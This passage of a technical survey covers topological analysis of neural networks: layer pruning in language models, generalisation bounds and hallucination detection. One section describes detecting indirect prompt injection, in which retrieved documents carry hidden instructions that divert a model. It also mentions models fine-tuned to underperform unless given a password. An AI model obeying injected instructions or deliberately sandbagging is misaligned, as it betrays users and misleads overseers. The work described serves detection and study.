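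The finding also covers only accurate networks, because Naitzat and colleagues excluded any that failed to reach their accuracy standard. The artificial data therefore can't show whether weaker networks simplify less. Among the networks they kept, the tanh ones simplified more slowly than the ReLU ones but were just as accurate. The speed of simplification is thus weak evidence about capability here, although Naitzat and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why ReLU works better in practice.

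Earlier theoretical work examined how complicated a network's decision regions can get. According to *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), Bianchini and Scarselli were the first to use Betti numbers for this, in 2014. They proved that, for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions, the sum of the Betti numbers can be exponentially larger with many hidden layers than with one. The 2023 paper extends the result to ReLU networks. Both results describe the most complicated region a network design could produce, which training may never reach.

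### Following a loop from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues computed the Betti numbers of each layer separately. If two successive layers each have five loops, we can't tell from the counts whether these are the same five. Ordinary persistent homology can't determine this either, because it requires nested complexes and the complexes of successive layers aren't nested. For example, two points can be neighbours in layer 5, move apart in layer 6 and be neighbours again in layer 7.

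Zigzag persistence solves the problem by placing between each pair of layers the complex of all the simplices they share. This intersection is contained in both:

K₁ ⊇ K₁∩K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂∩K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

The result is again a unique list of bars, but each bar now gives the layers over which a feature survives instead of a range of scales. Suppose four points form a square in layer 1, with links along the sides and none across. In layer 2, a link also joins two opposite corners, which creates two filled triangles and so fills in the loop. In layer 3 that link is gone. Zigzag persistence gives two separate bars, one ending before layer 2 and one starting after it, although the square in layer 3 has the same corners and sides as the one in layer 1.

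Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied this to four 32-layer language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Each point was the activation of a prompt's last token. They linked each point to its four nearest neighbours, filled in the simplices, and followed the loops through the layers. Using four neighbours gave the most holes.

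In a small demonstration, Gardinazzi and colleagues returned to the circle of months that Engels and colleagues had found by other means. They gave Mistral twelve prompts that asked for the month four months after a given one. The activations of the month tokens formed a loop that lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last token, where the model has to produce the answer, a loop lasted from layer 21 to layer 32.

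For the main experiments they used 8,000 prompts in 16 groups of 500. Their central measure is the share of the loops in layer ℓ₁ that survive without a break to layer ℓ₂:

Z(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) = (loops present in every layer from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂) / (loops present in ℓ₁)

Averaging Z over all the other layers, with weights |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|^α, gives one number per layer. A negative α gives nearby layers more weight and so emphasises short-lived loops, while a positive α emphasises long-lived ones.

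Gardinazzi and colleagues distinguish four phases. In the early layers, many loops form and soon vanish, which means the prompts are changing neighbours quickly. Loops that form in the middle layers tend to last. The next layers make only small adjustments, and in the last two or three layers the prompts rearrange again, presumably as the model prepares its output. The curves had similar shapes for all four models and for film reviews, general text, mathematics and code, although code differed somewhat in the middle layers. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each prompt, fewer loops survived between layers in the second half of the network, so the measure depends partly on token order.

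### Removing layers

If a run of layers hardly changes which prompts are neighbours, removing it might do little harm. Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers at different depths. Without early layers, the models did little better than chance on WinoGrande, a test of choosing between two ways to complete a sentence. Removing a block after the middle did much less harm, and removing the last few layers did more harm again. The experiment tests the effect of removing layers, and its results fit the four phases, but it doesn't show that the loops themselves matter.

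They then used the measure to prune models, removing every layer whose score for short-lived loops was within 10% of the maximum. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers with each of two existing methods, which prune the layers whose output is most similar to their input. The two similarity methods removed the same layers as each other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the full model, after pruning by zigzag persistence, and after pruning by similarity, in that order. MMLU tests knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation. Both have four options per question. Pythia has no MMLU scores because it was not designed for that format.

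| Model | Layers removed (zigzag; similarity) | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27; 21–28 | 45.7 → 37.4; 44.0 | 58.5 → 44.7; 42.8 | 74.4 → 68.7; 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28; 20–28 | 65.1 → 53.4; 53.4 | 61.4 → 41.6; 41.6 | 77.1 → 70.0; 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29; 19–28 | 62.4 → 53.2; 38.2 | 62.8 → 36.7; 34.5 | 77.4 → 66.5; 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 19–29; 18–28 | none | 49.7 → 31.4; 35.0 | 63.3 → 55.7; 58.1 |

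Gardinazzi and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of the similarity methods, which seems fair. They also tested the methods on three more benchmarks. Across all six, zigzag pruning did better in 8 of the 15 comparisons in which the methods removed different layers.

The comparison is narrow, though, because the choices are either identical or the same block shifted by one layer. Every difference in accuracy therefore comes from exchanging a layer at one end of the block for one at the other. For Mistral on MMLU, that exchange changes accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy is evidently very sensitive to particular layers near the ends of the block, and four models are too few to show whether zigzag persistence identifies those layers or chose the better block by chance.

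Both kinds of pruning also substantially reduce performance. Random guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, so Mistral lost more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the zigzag approach to models that process images as well as text.

Gardinazzi and colleagues also noticed that models with higher peaks for long-lived loops tended to perform worse. Pythia had the highest peak and Mistral the lowest. This is a correlation across four models, which differ in many other ways.

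### Inputs that carry an attack

Adversarial inputs bear more directly on reliability. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) examined six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In its main comparison, each input combined a user's request with a retrieved document. Some documents were clean, and others were "poisoned" with a hidden instruction meant to divert the model from the request (indirect prompt injection).

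The points were again the activations of each input's last token. For every layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, with 4,096 activations in each sample. They computed a barcode for each sample and reduced it to 41 features, such as the number of bars, the average scale at which bars end, and persistence entropy.

Poisoned inputs produced fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. Their H₀ bars also ended later on average. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression because there were fewer features, although the points themselves were more spread out. They report the same pattern in two models fine-tuned to deliberately underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

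In Mistral 7B, the average end of the H₀ bars separated clean from poisoned inputs better than any other feature at every layer. It equals the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so it measures how far apart neighbouring points lie and can be computed without any topology. Fay and colleagues caution that the H₀ and H₁ features are strongly correlated, so the loops that H₁ describes may matter too.

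A simple classifier using the barcode features distinguished clean from poisoned samples with 100% accuracy in all five layers that Fay and colleagues list for Mistral. As baselines, they trained linear classifiers on the activations. In layer 1, the best baseline reached 99.5% and logistic regression reached 87%. From layer 8 on, the best baseline also reached 100%.

These figures aren't comparable, because the baselines classify one input at a time, while the barcode classifier gets 4,096 inputs that are all clean or all poisoned. If the two kinds of input differ on some normally distributed quantity by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best cut-off classifies single inputs with about 52% accuracy. Averaging that quantity over 4,096 independent inputs makes the noise 64 times smaller and raises the accuracy to 99.9%. A security filter has to judge inputs individually, so the linear classifiers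 are the relevant result.

The samples also overlap, because drawing 64 samples of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations of each kind and the whole test set has only about 62,000 examples. Samples used to train the barcode classifier must therefore share many inputs with those used to test it, which makes perfect accuracy easier to reach.

Fay and colleagues present the barcodes mainly as a way to understand how the activations differ and say that they complement linear methods. They also tried a version that works on a single input, plotting each unit as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two layers. Most points lie near the diagonal, because activations change little between neighbouring layers, but units that change a lot can form loops. Fay and colleagues report that clean and adversarial inputs also differ in these plots.

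All of these labels describe the input. Detecting poisoned documents is useful, but a model may ignore a hidden instruction, so telling clean inputs from poisoned ones doesn't show which attacks will succeed.

### What fine-tuning changes first

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used the same 41 features to follow four models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The models were TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Phi-3-mini had already learned to follow instructions, while the other three were base models, trained only to predict text. The researchers fine-tuned each model in three separate runs, using examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, for 12 runs in total.

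At each saved stage of training, or checkpoint, they gave the model the same 750 prompts, a third of them designed to elicit harmful answers, and computed barcodes from the last-token activations in five layers. They measured the speed of change as the Wasserstein distance between the H₁ barcodes of successive checkpoints. If vₜ is that distance at step t and T is the last step, the share of the movement in the first third of training is

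C = (sum of vₜ for t ≤ T/3) / (sum of all vₜ)

They shuffled the checkpoints and recomputed C to see what it would be without any real order in time. The true value was significantly higher than the shuffled ones in 11 of the 12 runs, all except Gemma trained on helpful answers. Checkpoints saved every five steps showed a burst of change that peaked within about the first 20 steps and then died down. The burst appeared again when they retrained three of the models with different random seeds.

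Over the same period, the base models' refusal rates for harmful requests stayed at about 2–3%, while those of Phi-3 rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training examples. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects changes that coarse measures of behaviour miss.

That conclusion holds for refusals, but Malhotra and colleagues counted refusals on only 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two of them. They also measured the change in the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and this finer measure of behaviour did show the burst. In the nine runs for which they compare the timing, the topological peak came one checkpoint earlier in five and at the same checkpoint in four, so the models' behaviour was changing almost as soon as their activations were.

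The burst can also be detected without topology, from the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance or the average distance between its points. These measures soon return to their baseline, whereas the H₁ barcodes keep changing, which Malhotra and colleagues take as evidence that the barcodes capture something more. They may be right, but they also found that a random Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension produces about 238 loops. The Wasserstein distance between barcodes adds up the shifts of all the bars, so slight movements among hundreds of meaningless loops could keep it high.

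The same random cloud had an H₀ persistence entropy of about 5.07 nats, close to the values in the fine-tuned models. A cloud of 160 points has 159 finite bars, so its entropy can be at most ln 159, which is also about 5.07. The random cloud's bars are therefore nearly equal in length, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. So Malhotra and colleagues rely on the 41 features together and avoid reading much into any one of them.

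They also compared the three kinds of training examples. By the end of training, the barcodes had moved in broadly the same direction for all three, usually furthest for harmless answers. But they did only one full run per model and kind of example, so they couldn't test whether the final differences were larger than those between two runs on the same examples. During the early burst, for which they had three seeds, the kinds of example were statistically indistinguishable.

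None of this is yet evidence about reliability. Any training that alters a network's weights will alter its activations, so a measure that responds to activations will change too. It is informative about reliability only if it distinguishes runs that make a model safer from runs that don't. The early burst did not do so in these data, since it appeared in nearly every run while refusals rose clearly only in Phi-3. A more promising experiment would use the barcodes of early checkpoints to predict final refusal rates, then check the predictions on models that weren't used to fit the rule. An even stronger test would suppress the change in shape during training and see whether the behaviour still changes.

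### A complex built from test scores

*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying topology directly to capability, using a "capability complex" built from test scores rather than activations. Each point stands for a task, such as adding two numbers, and each edge for the ability to combine two tasks or transfer between them. A filled face stands for a joint skill that involves all the tasks on its boundary. Researchers would write a test for each point, edge and face, run it with several phrasings and random seeds, and take the median score.

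An element belongs to the complex at threshold θ if it and everything on its boundary score at least θ. Lowering θ can only add elements, so the complexes at a single checkpoint form an ordinary filtration. During training, a model can forget one skill as it learns another, so elements can leave the complex as well as join it. Tracking the complex across checkpoints therefore requires zigzag persistence.

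Liu and colleagues prove that adding a single element of dimension n either creates a feature in Hₙ or removes one from Hₙ₋₁. For example, a new edge closes a loop if its ends are already connected and joins two pieces if they aren't.

Liu and colleagues work through an example by hand. Tasks a, b and c start with edges ab and bc. A loop appears when the model masters the edge ca and disappears when the model forgets it. The model then learns a task d with edges cd and da, which creates a new loop through all four tasks. Zigzag persistence gives two short bars, one for each loop. Liu and colleagues leave it to behavioural tests to determine whether the second loop counts as recovery of a lost ability or as something new.

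The paper's results are definitions, proofs and this example. It contains no experiment and states that the work used no external data or code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Betti numbers don't measure how much a model can do. A model can master many more tasks without any Betti number changing, and β₁ falls by one whether the model loses ability by forgetting an edge of a loop or gains ability by learning the joint skill that fills the loop.

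Applying the idea would take a lot of testing, because each pair or triple of tasks that researchers include needs its own test with known correct answers, and twenty tasks have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The barcode would also depend on which pairs and triples they included. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix the tests, thresholds and null models before looking at the results, and to call a change in the barcode a candidate for a new capability only if the model also improves on a separate, unseen task. They note that researchers could also compute barcodes from the same model's activations, and that it is an open empirical question whether the two kinds of barcode would agree.

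## Predicting test error from weights, neuron correlations and training paths

A topological measure would be especially useful if it could predict how well a network will do on new data before anyone collects and labels that data. Researchers have tried to do this from a network's weights, from the correlations between its neurons, and from the path its weights take during training.

These studies usually try to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rates on new data and on training data. Many of their classifiers get every training example right, so the gap equals the error rate on new data. But a classifier that gets half of the training examples and half of the new ones right has no gap, despite its 50% error rate.

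### Weights: neural persistence

Rieck and colleagues introduced neural persistence in 2019. It treats a layer as a graph, with a node for each unit on either side of the layer and an edge for each weight. Each edge's strength is the absolute value of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network, so it lies between 0 and 1. The filtration adds edges from strongest to weakest. When an edge of strength w joins two separate pieces of the graph, it ends an H₀ bar of length 1 − w.

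A layer's neural persistence is the square root of the sum of its squared bar lengths. Dividing this by √(N − 1), where N is the number of nodes, makes layers of different sizes comparable, and averaging the results over the layers gives a value for the network.

Suppose a layer connects inputs a and b to outputs c and d, with strengths of 1 for ac, 0.8 for bd, 0.5 for ad and 0.1 for bc. The first three edges end bars of length 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the last has no effect because all four units are already connected. The neural persistence is √(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54, and dividing it by √3 gives about 0.31. In a layer with 1,000 units on each side, only 1,999 of the million weights end a bar.

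Rieck and colleagues stopped training when neural persistence had not risen by more than a small amount for a set number of passes through the training data. The usual method stops when performance on held-back labelled examples no longer improves, whereas their rule allows all the labelled examples to be used for training. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, note that neural persistence reflects many properties of convergence and can distinguish weights that underfit, overfit or fit the data well. But weights can also settle after a network has memorised its training data, so a plateau in neural persistence doesn't prove that the network will perform well on new data.

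In 2023, Girrbach and colleagues found that neural persistence mostly tracks the variance of the weights and how concentrated the large weights are on particular units. They found no relevant concentration in the later layers of deep networks, so neural persistence there is roughly equivalent to the variance, which can be computed directly. They proposed a replacement that builds one filtration for the whole network, so that it can also reflect how the layers connect.

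### Correlations between neurons

Corneanu and colleagues (2020) built their graph from activity instead of weights. In the point clouds of the previous sections, each point was an input or a moment in time. Here each point is a neuron, described by its activations on many training inputs. The distance between neurons i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − |corr(i, j)|

so two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are 0.1 apart. The result is called a functional graph. Corneanu and colleagues summarised its barcode by the average length and average midpoint of the bars, and fitted a linear model that predicts the generalisation gap from these numbers.

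The method was hard to apply to large networks. Birdal and colleagues tried it and found that the computation it required grew with the square of the number of weights, and that many of their networks gave degenerate barcodes.

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, made the computation practical by sampling. They used 2,000 training inputs and drew 3,000 neurons at a time, favouring neurons that were often the most active in the network. They repeated the draw 20 times for each network and combined the barcode summaries.

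They tested the method on image classifiers from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, using one collection of 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and another of 54 trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They repeatedly split each collection in half, fitted a linear model on one half and predicted the gaps in the other. The table compares the average R squared of these predictions with that of the competition's three winning measures, fitted in the same way.

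| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of barcode summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex (consistency of internal representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize (robustness to altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn (a graph of internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The barcodes rank second in both columns. On CIFAR-10, Always Generalize has a large and statistically significant lead, while the barcodes' lead over BrAIn is not significant. On SVHN, Interpex's lead over the barcodes is not significant either. Always Generalize predicts the gap well in both collections without using topology.

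The barcode figures are also slightly inflated. Ballester and colleagues tried eleven combinations of summaries, each in H₀, H₁ and both together, and the table shows the best of these 33 options for each collection, chosen by the same scores it reports. The best summaries were simple averages and standard deviations of the scales at which bars begin and end. Summaries that emphasise the longest bars did worse, so the short bars in these networks apparently carry some useful information.

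A larger concern is that a model could predict the gap fairly well just by inferring a network's depth from the summaries, since depth strongly influences the gap in these collections. When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against their summaries, the networks formed clear clusters by number of layers. Their comparison has no baseline that uses depth alone.

Mixing depths even reverses one of the trends among the SVHN networks. Among networks of the same depth, a higher average end point for the H₀ bars goes with a smaller gap, but across all 54 networks it goes with a larger one. A rule fitted to all 54 using that average would therefore tend to misidentify which of two equally deep networks has the smaller gap.

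A plausible explanation for the trend at fixed depth is that when the H₀ bars end late, the neurons are weakly correlated and have probably learned more varied features. In separate proof-of-concept experiments, Ballester and colleagues penalised the strongest correlations during training while keeping some redundancy, and this reduced the gap more than several common methods did. These experiments provide interventional evidence for reducing correlations, but they don't show that the barcode adds anything to the correlations themselves.

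### From a training path to a bound

The weights and correlations above describe a network after training, but theorists have also tried to bound the generalisation gap using the shape of the path the weights take during training. This path runs through a space with one dimension for each parameter. If training continues with a constant learning rate (which sets the size of the steps), the weights keep moving even after the training loss has levelled off.

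The argument starts with a finite list of N networks, chosen before anyone looks at the training data. If the loss lies between 0 and B and there are n training examples, then with high probability the largest gap between training and test loss for any network in the list is at most about B√(log N / n). Because N appears only inside a logarithm, this bound grows slowly as the list gets longer.

A continuous path contains infinitely many networks, but we can cover it with balls of radius δ and treat all the networks in a ball as one. For small δ, the number of balls grows roughly as δ⁻ᵈ, where d is the box-counting dimension of the path. Its logarithm is d log(1/δ), so the bound becomes roughly

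gap ≲ B√(d log(1/δ) / n)

plus a small error for treating neighbours as identical. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a very jagged path has a higher dimension that need not be a whole number. Classical bounds have the number of parameters where this one has d. If d is small, the argument could explain why networks with millions of parameters don't have enormous gaps.

Two steps need extra assumptions. Networks in the same ball must behave alike, and early versions of the argument ensure this by assuming that the losses at two weight vectors differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. The networks on the path also depend on the training data rather than being chosen in advance, so the proofs include a term or constant for this dependence, often the mutual information between the data and the path.

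Şimşekli and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2020, modelling training as a continuous random process with occasional large jumps. Birdal and colleagues dropped that model and used the persistent-homology dimension. This dimension is defined using the lengths of H₀ bars, and it equals the box-counting dimension for any bounded set of weight vectors.

### Estimating the dimension

To estimate the dimension, Birdal and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the last steps of training and computed the total H₀ persistence E of each, which is the length of its minimum spanning tree. They then plotted log E against log n, where n now stands for the number of sampled points, and fitted a straight line with slope m. The estimated dimension is

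d = 1 / (1 − m)

For example, if n points are scattered over a square, neighbours are about n^(−1/2) apart, so the tree's n − 1 edges have a total length of about n^(1/2). The slope is therefore 0.5, and the formula gives a dimension of 2. For points along a line, the tree's length barely changes as more are added, so the slope is near 0 and the dimension near 1. At high dimensions, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the slope, since a slope of 0.90 gives 10 and a slope of 0.92 gives 12.5.

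On artificial paths with a known dimension between 1 and 2, the estimates were close to the truth but slightly too high. On real networks, a higher dimension usually went with a larger gap. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained on CIFAR-100, the Kendall rank correlation between the two was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. (The batch size is the number of examples used for each training step.)

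Birdal and colleagues also trained a small network with a penalty added to its loss, equal to the estimated dimension of its latest 50 or so training steps. This raised test accuracy, most clearly at learning rates where the network otherwise trained badly. They compared it only with training without the penalty, so the benefit may have come from steadier steps in general.

Their bound is difficult to use as a guarantee. With 50,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, a dimension of 2, and the most favourable assumption about how the path depends on the data, the bound on the gap at 95% confidence is about 0.17 if L is 1 and 0.38 if L is 1,000. Nobody knows these constants for a real network, and the theorem holds only when the number of examples is "sufficiently large". A computer also takes a finite number of steps, and any finite set of points has dimension 0, so the estimated dimension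 approximates that of a continuous path the computer never follows.

Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, removed the assumption about L by changing the distance. They measured the distance between two weight vectors w and w′ by how differently the corresponding networks do on the training examples:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |loss of w on example i − loss of w′ on example i|

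Two weight vectors that compute the same function are now at distance 0, however far apart they are in parameter space. The theorem still requires a bounded loss and has a more complicated mutual-information term. For classifiers, Dupuis and colleagues computed the distance from cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has no upper bound. They couldn't count errors instead, because a finite training set has only finitely many error patterns, and a finite set has dimension 0.

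The experiments covered all 36 combinations of six learning rates and six batch sizes. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the loss-based dimension had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.86 for the dimension based on Euclidean distance. It also did better in the other experiments, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and California house prices.

### The learning rate behind the correlation

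Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated these experiments on the same six-by-six grid. They trained each network until it converged, then computed both dimensions from a further 5,000 training steps. As baselines, they added the norm (overall size) of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Researchers set this ratio before training starts, so it isn't a measurement of the network. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap.

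| Quantity | 7-layer network, MNIST | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network, house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean dimension | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Loss-based dimension | 0.88 | −0.31 | 0.67 |
| Norm of the final weights | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.87 |
| Learning rate / batch size | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.15 |

On both image tasks, the ratio alone ranks the networks almost exactly by their gaps, which makes the correlations of 0.78 and 0.88 less impressive. On house prices the ratio does poorly, but the norm still does better than both dimensions. However, the norm correlates positively with the gap on one task and negatively on the others, so nobody could use it on a new task without first finding out whether the correlation is positive or negative there.

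The −0.31 for AlexNet contradicts the 0.93 that Dupuis and colleagues reported for the same measure. Several networks trained with high learning rates had very high loss-based dimensions but small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these cases appeared in their experiments and not in the earlier ones. They ran the AlexNet grid with one random seed and the other networks with ten, so the AlexNet figure is less certain than the rest.

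They then computed the partial correlation between dimension and gap at each batch size, controlling for the learning rate. For the 7-layer MNIST network, the Euclidean dimension's partial correlation was 0.81 at the smallest batch size but only 0.19 at the largest, which is not significantly different from zero. The loss-based dimension's partial correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.30 but stayed significant at every batch size.

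For the house-price networks, the loss-based dimension had a significant negative partial correlation with the gap, as low as −0.82, in seven of the twelve combinations of network and batch size. The learning rate therefore doesn't fully explain the link, but networks with higher dimensions tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the measure is supposed to indicate.

Tan and colleagues also ran a stricter test using conditional mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent at every fixed setting. They compared its value with those they got after shuffling results among networks with the same learning rate and batch size. They found no significant link between dimension and gap in 20 of 24 tests on the MNIST networks, but did find one in most tests on the house-price networks.

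The MNIST result means that most of the original correlation came from comparing networks with different settings. It doesn't prove independence. Fixing the settings leaves only ten networks in each group, which differ only in their random seeds, so a weak link could easily go unnoticed.

Two further experiments varied something other than the settings. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorised them, and then on the correct labels. This method, called adversarial initialisation, produced networks that generalise badly. For a 5-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower for the bad networks than for normally trained ones. For AlexNet, both were higher, as they should be if they predict test error. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when the measures fail.

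The other experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As the width grew, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern called double descent, while the gap moved steadily in one direction. The Euclidean dimension also showed double descent, so it tracked test accuracy rather than the gap it is meant to predict. The loss-based dimension was unstable and tracked neither. These results are averages over only three seeds.

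These results don't refute the theorems. An upper bound allows a network with a high dimension to have a small gap. It also allows a large gap at a low dimension if the mutual-information term is large, and Tan and colleagues suspect that this term dominates in some of their experiments. They point out that the learning rate directly affects the spread of the saved weight vectors, which would explain why the dimension follows the learning rate so closely. A researcher who computes the dimension of a training path may therefore learn little that they couldn't infer from the training settings.

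### Bounds for a finite number of steps

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with a different weakness, the gap between continuous theory and training in steps. They gave up the dimension and proved bounds that use quantities computed directly from a finite set of weight vectors. One is total H₀ persistence, the spanning-tree length E. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the largest gap on the path is at most

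2B√(2 log(1 + KE) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B√((I + log(1/ζ)) / 2n)

where I is a form of mutual information between the training data and the path. With the loss-based distance, K is 4√n/B.

The other quantity, positive magnitude, is a variant of magnitude, which can be read as the effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale s. Each point b gets a weight β(b), chosen so that for every point a, the sum of e^(−s·distance(a, b)) β(b) over all points b equals 1. Magnitude is the sum of these weights. Two points at distance r have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. In larger sets some weights can be negative, and positive magnitude adds up only the positive ones.

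The topological part of the first bound is small enough to be meaningful. With 50,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a path of 5,000 networks, the tree's total length is at most 4,999 under the loss-based distance. At that length, the first two terms add up to 5.8 percentage points. A tree a thousand times shorter would lower this only to 4.6 points, because the length is inside a logarithm.

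But the standard bound for a finite set, which counts the networks and ignores the distances between them, does better, giving 3.7 points for 5,000 networks. The tree improves on this only if its total length is below about 0.15, which requires the networks on the path to be nearly identical.

The mutual-information term is a bigger obstacle. In this example, the bound would exceed 100% if the mutual information rose above about 9,900 nats, or 0.2 nats per training example. Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to estimate the mutual information for such a path, and they acknowledge that the bounds therefore can't be fully computed. They present the topological quantities mainly as measures that correlate with the gap.

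On that test, the new measures clearly did better than the dimension. Andreeva and colleagues took networks that already had high training accuracy and trained them for another 5,000 steps on a six-by-six grid of learning rates and batch sizes. Two of the networks in the table, ViT and Swin, are vision transformers, which use attention to process images. The other two process graphs, here made from images of digits. The figures are Kendall rank correlations between the gap and each measure, with the measures computed using the loss-based distance. Each correlation was calculated by varying one setting at a time and averaging the results.

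| Network and data | Persistent-homology dimension | Total H₀ persistence | Positive magnitude (s = √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, digits | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, digits | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The dimension's score for ViT was low overall, but its correlation was 0.93 when only the learning rate varied and −0.67 when only the batch size varied. For total H₀ persistence, the corresponding correlations were 0.95 and 0.67.

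The improvement doesn't settle the objection about training settings. Varying only the learning rate stops the batch size from distorting the result, but the learning rate can still affect both the measure and the gap. Total H₀ persistence may be more sensitive to this than the dimension. A higher learning rate tends to spread out the points on a path, and if every distance doubles, total persistence doubles while the dimension stays the same. The main comparison includes only topological measures, so it doesn't show whether they beat the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which did well in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

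A later paper, *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability* (Tuci et al., 2025), replaces the term that nobody can compute with a parameter for how much the training path changes when the training data change slightly. This parameter is easier to interpret, but a numerical guarantee still requires deriving or estimating its value for the training method in question.

None of the networks in the experiments described here is a language model, and Andreeva and colleagues left large language models to future work. One difficulty is storage, since 5,000 successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter model would fill 70 terabytes at two bytes per weight. For vision transformers, Andreeva and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly projecting the weights into fewer dimensions, which changed the distances by at most about 5%. They suspect, however, that the projection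 contributed to the poorer results with Euclidean distance. Another difficulty is that they start the path near a local minimum of the training loss, whereas developers usually stop training large language models before reaching one.

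## Detecting false answers from the topology of attention and token states

The measures in the previous section describe a whole network, but someone using a language model usually wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Researchers call an answer a hallucination if it is false or if the source the model was given doesn't support it. Several groups have tried to detect hallucinations from a model's attention weights.

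### From attention weights to a graph

Take a prompt of two tokens, p₁ and p₂, and a response of two tokens, r₁ and r₂. One attention head might produce these weights:

| Attending token | p₁ | p₂ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1.0 | | | |
| p₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| r₁ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| r₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The upper right of the attention matrix is empty because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In an attention graph, each token is a node, and the length of the edge between two tokens is one minus the attention weight. Token r₁ attends to p₁ with a weight of 0.7, so the edge between them has length 0.3. The edge between r₂ and r₁ has length 0.4.

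These lengths are not true distances, because the direct edge from r₂ to p₁ has length 0.9 while the route through r₁ totals only 0.7. Persistent homology still works because a Vietoris-Rips filtration needs only a number for each pair of points.

### How closely a response is tied to its prompt

Many systems retrieve documents relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues designed the detector TOHA for this setting (*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, 2025). They expected a faithful response to stay close to the prompt in the attention graph.

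To measure this, they set all distances between prompt tokens to 0, which merges the prompt into a single piece, and compute the graph's total H₀ persistence. This is the smallest total length of edges that connects every response token to the prompt. The score is this total divided by the number of response tokens, which in the example is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. If the largest weight r₁ gave any prompt token were 0.2, and r₂ gave r₁ a weight of 0.3 and every prompt token less than that, the edges would have lengths of 0.8 and 0.7, and the score would rise to 0.75.

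Only some heads are useful, so TOHA needs a small set of labelled responses, normally 100, to find them. For each head, Bazarova and colleagues subtract the average score of the supported responses from that of the hallucinated ones. They rank the heads by this difference and average the scores of the top heads, using at most ten. The same four heads stood out on three data sets in Mistral 7B, and the same three did in Llama 2 7B.

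Some of these heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which find earlier text to repeat. Researchers can identify copying heads without labelled hallucinations. Using only the top four copying heads gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), compared with 0.90 for the full method. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.77 with four heads and 0.89 with the full method.

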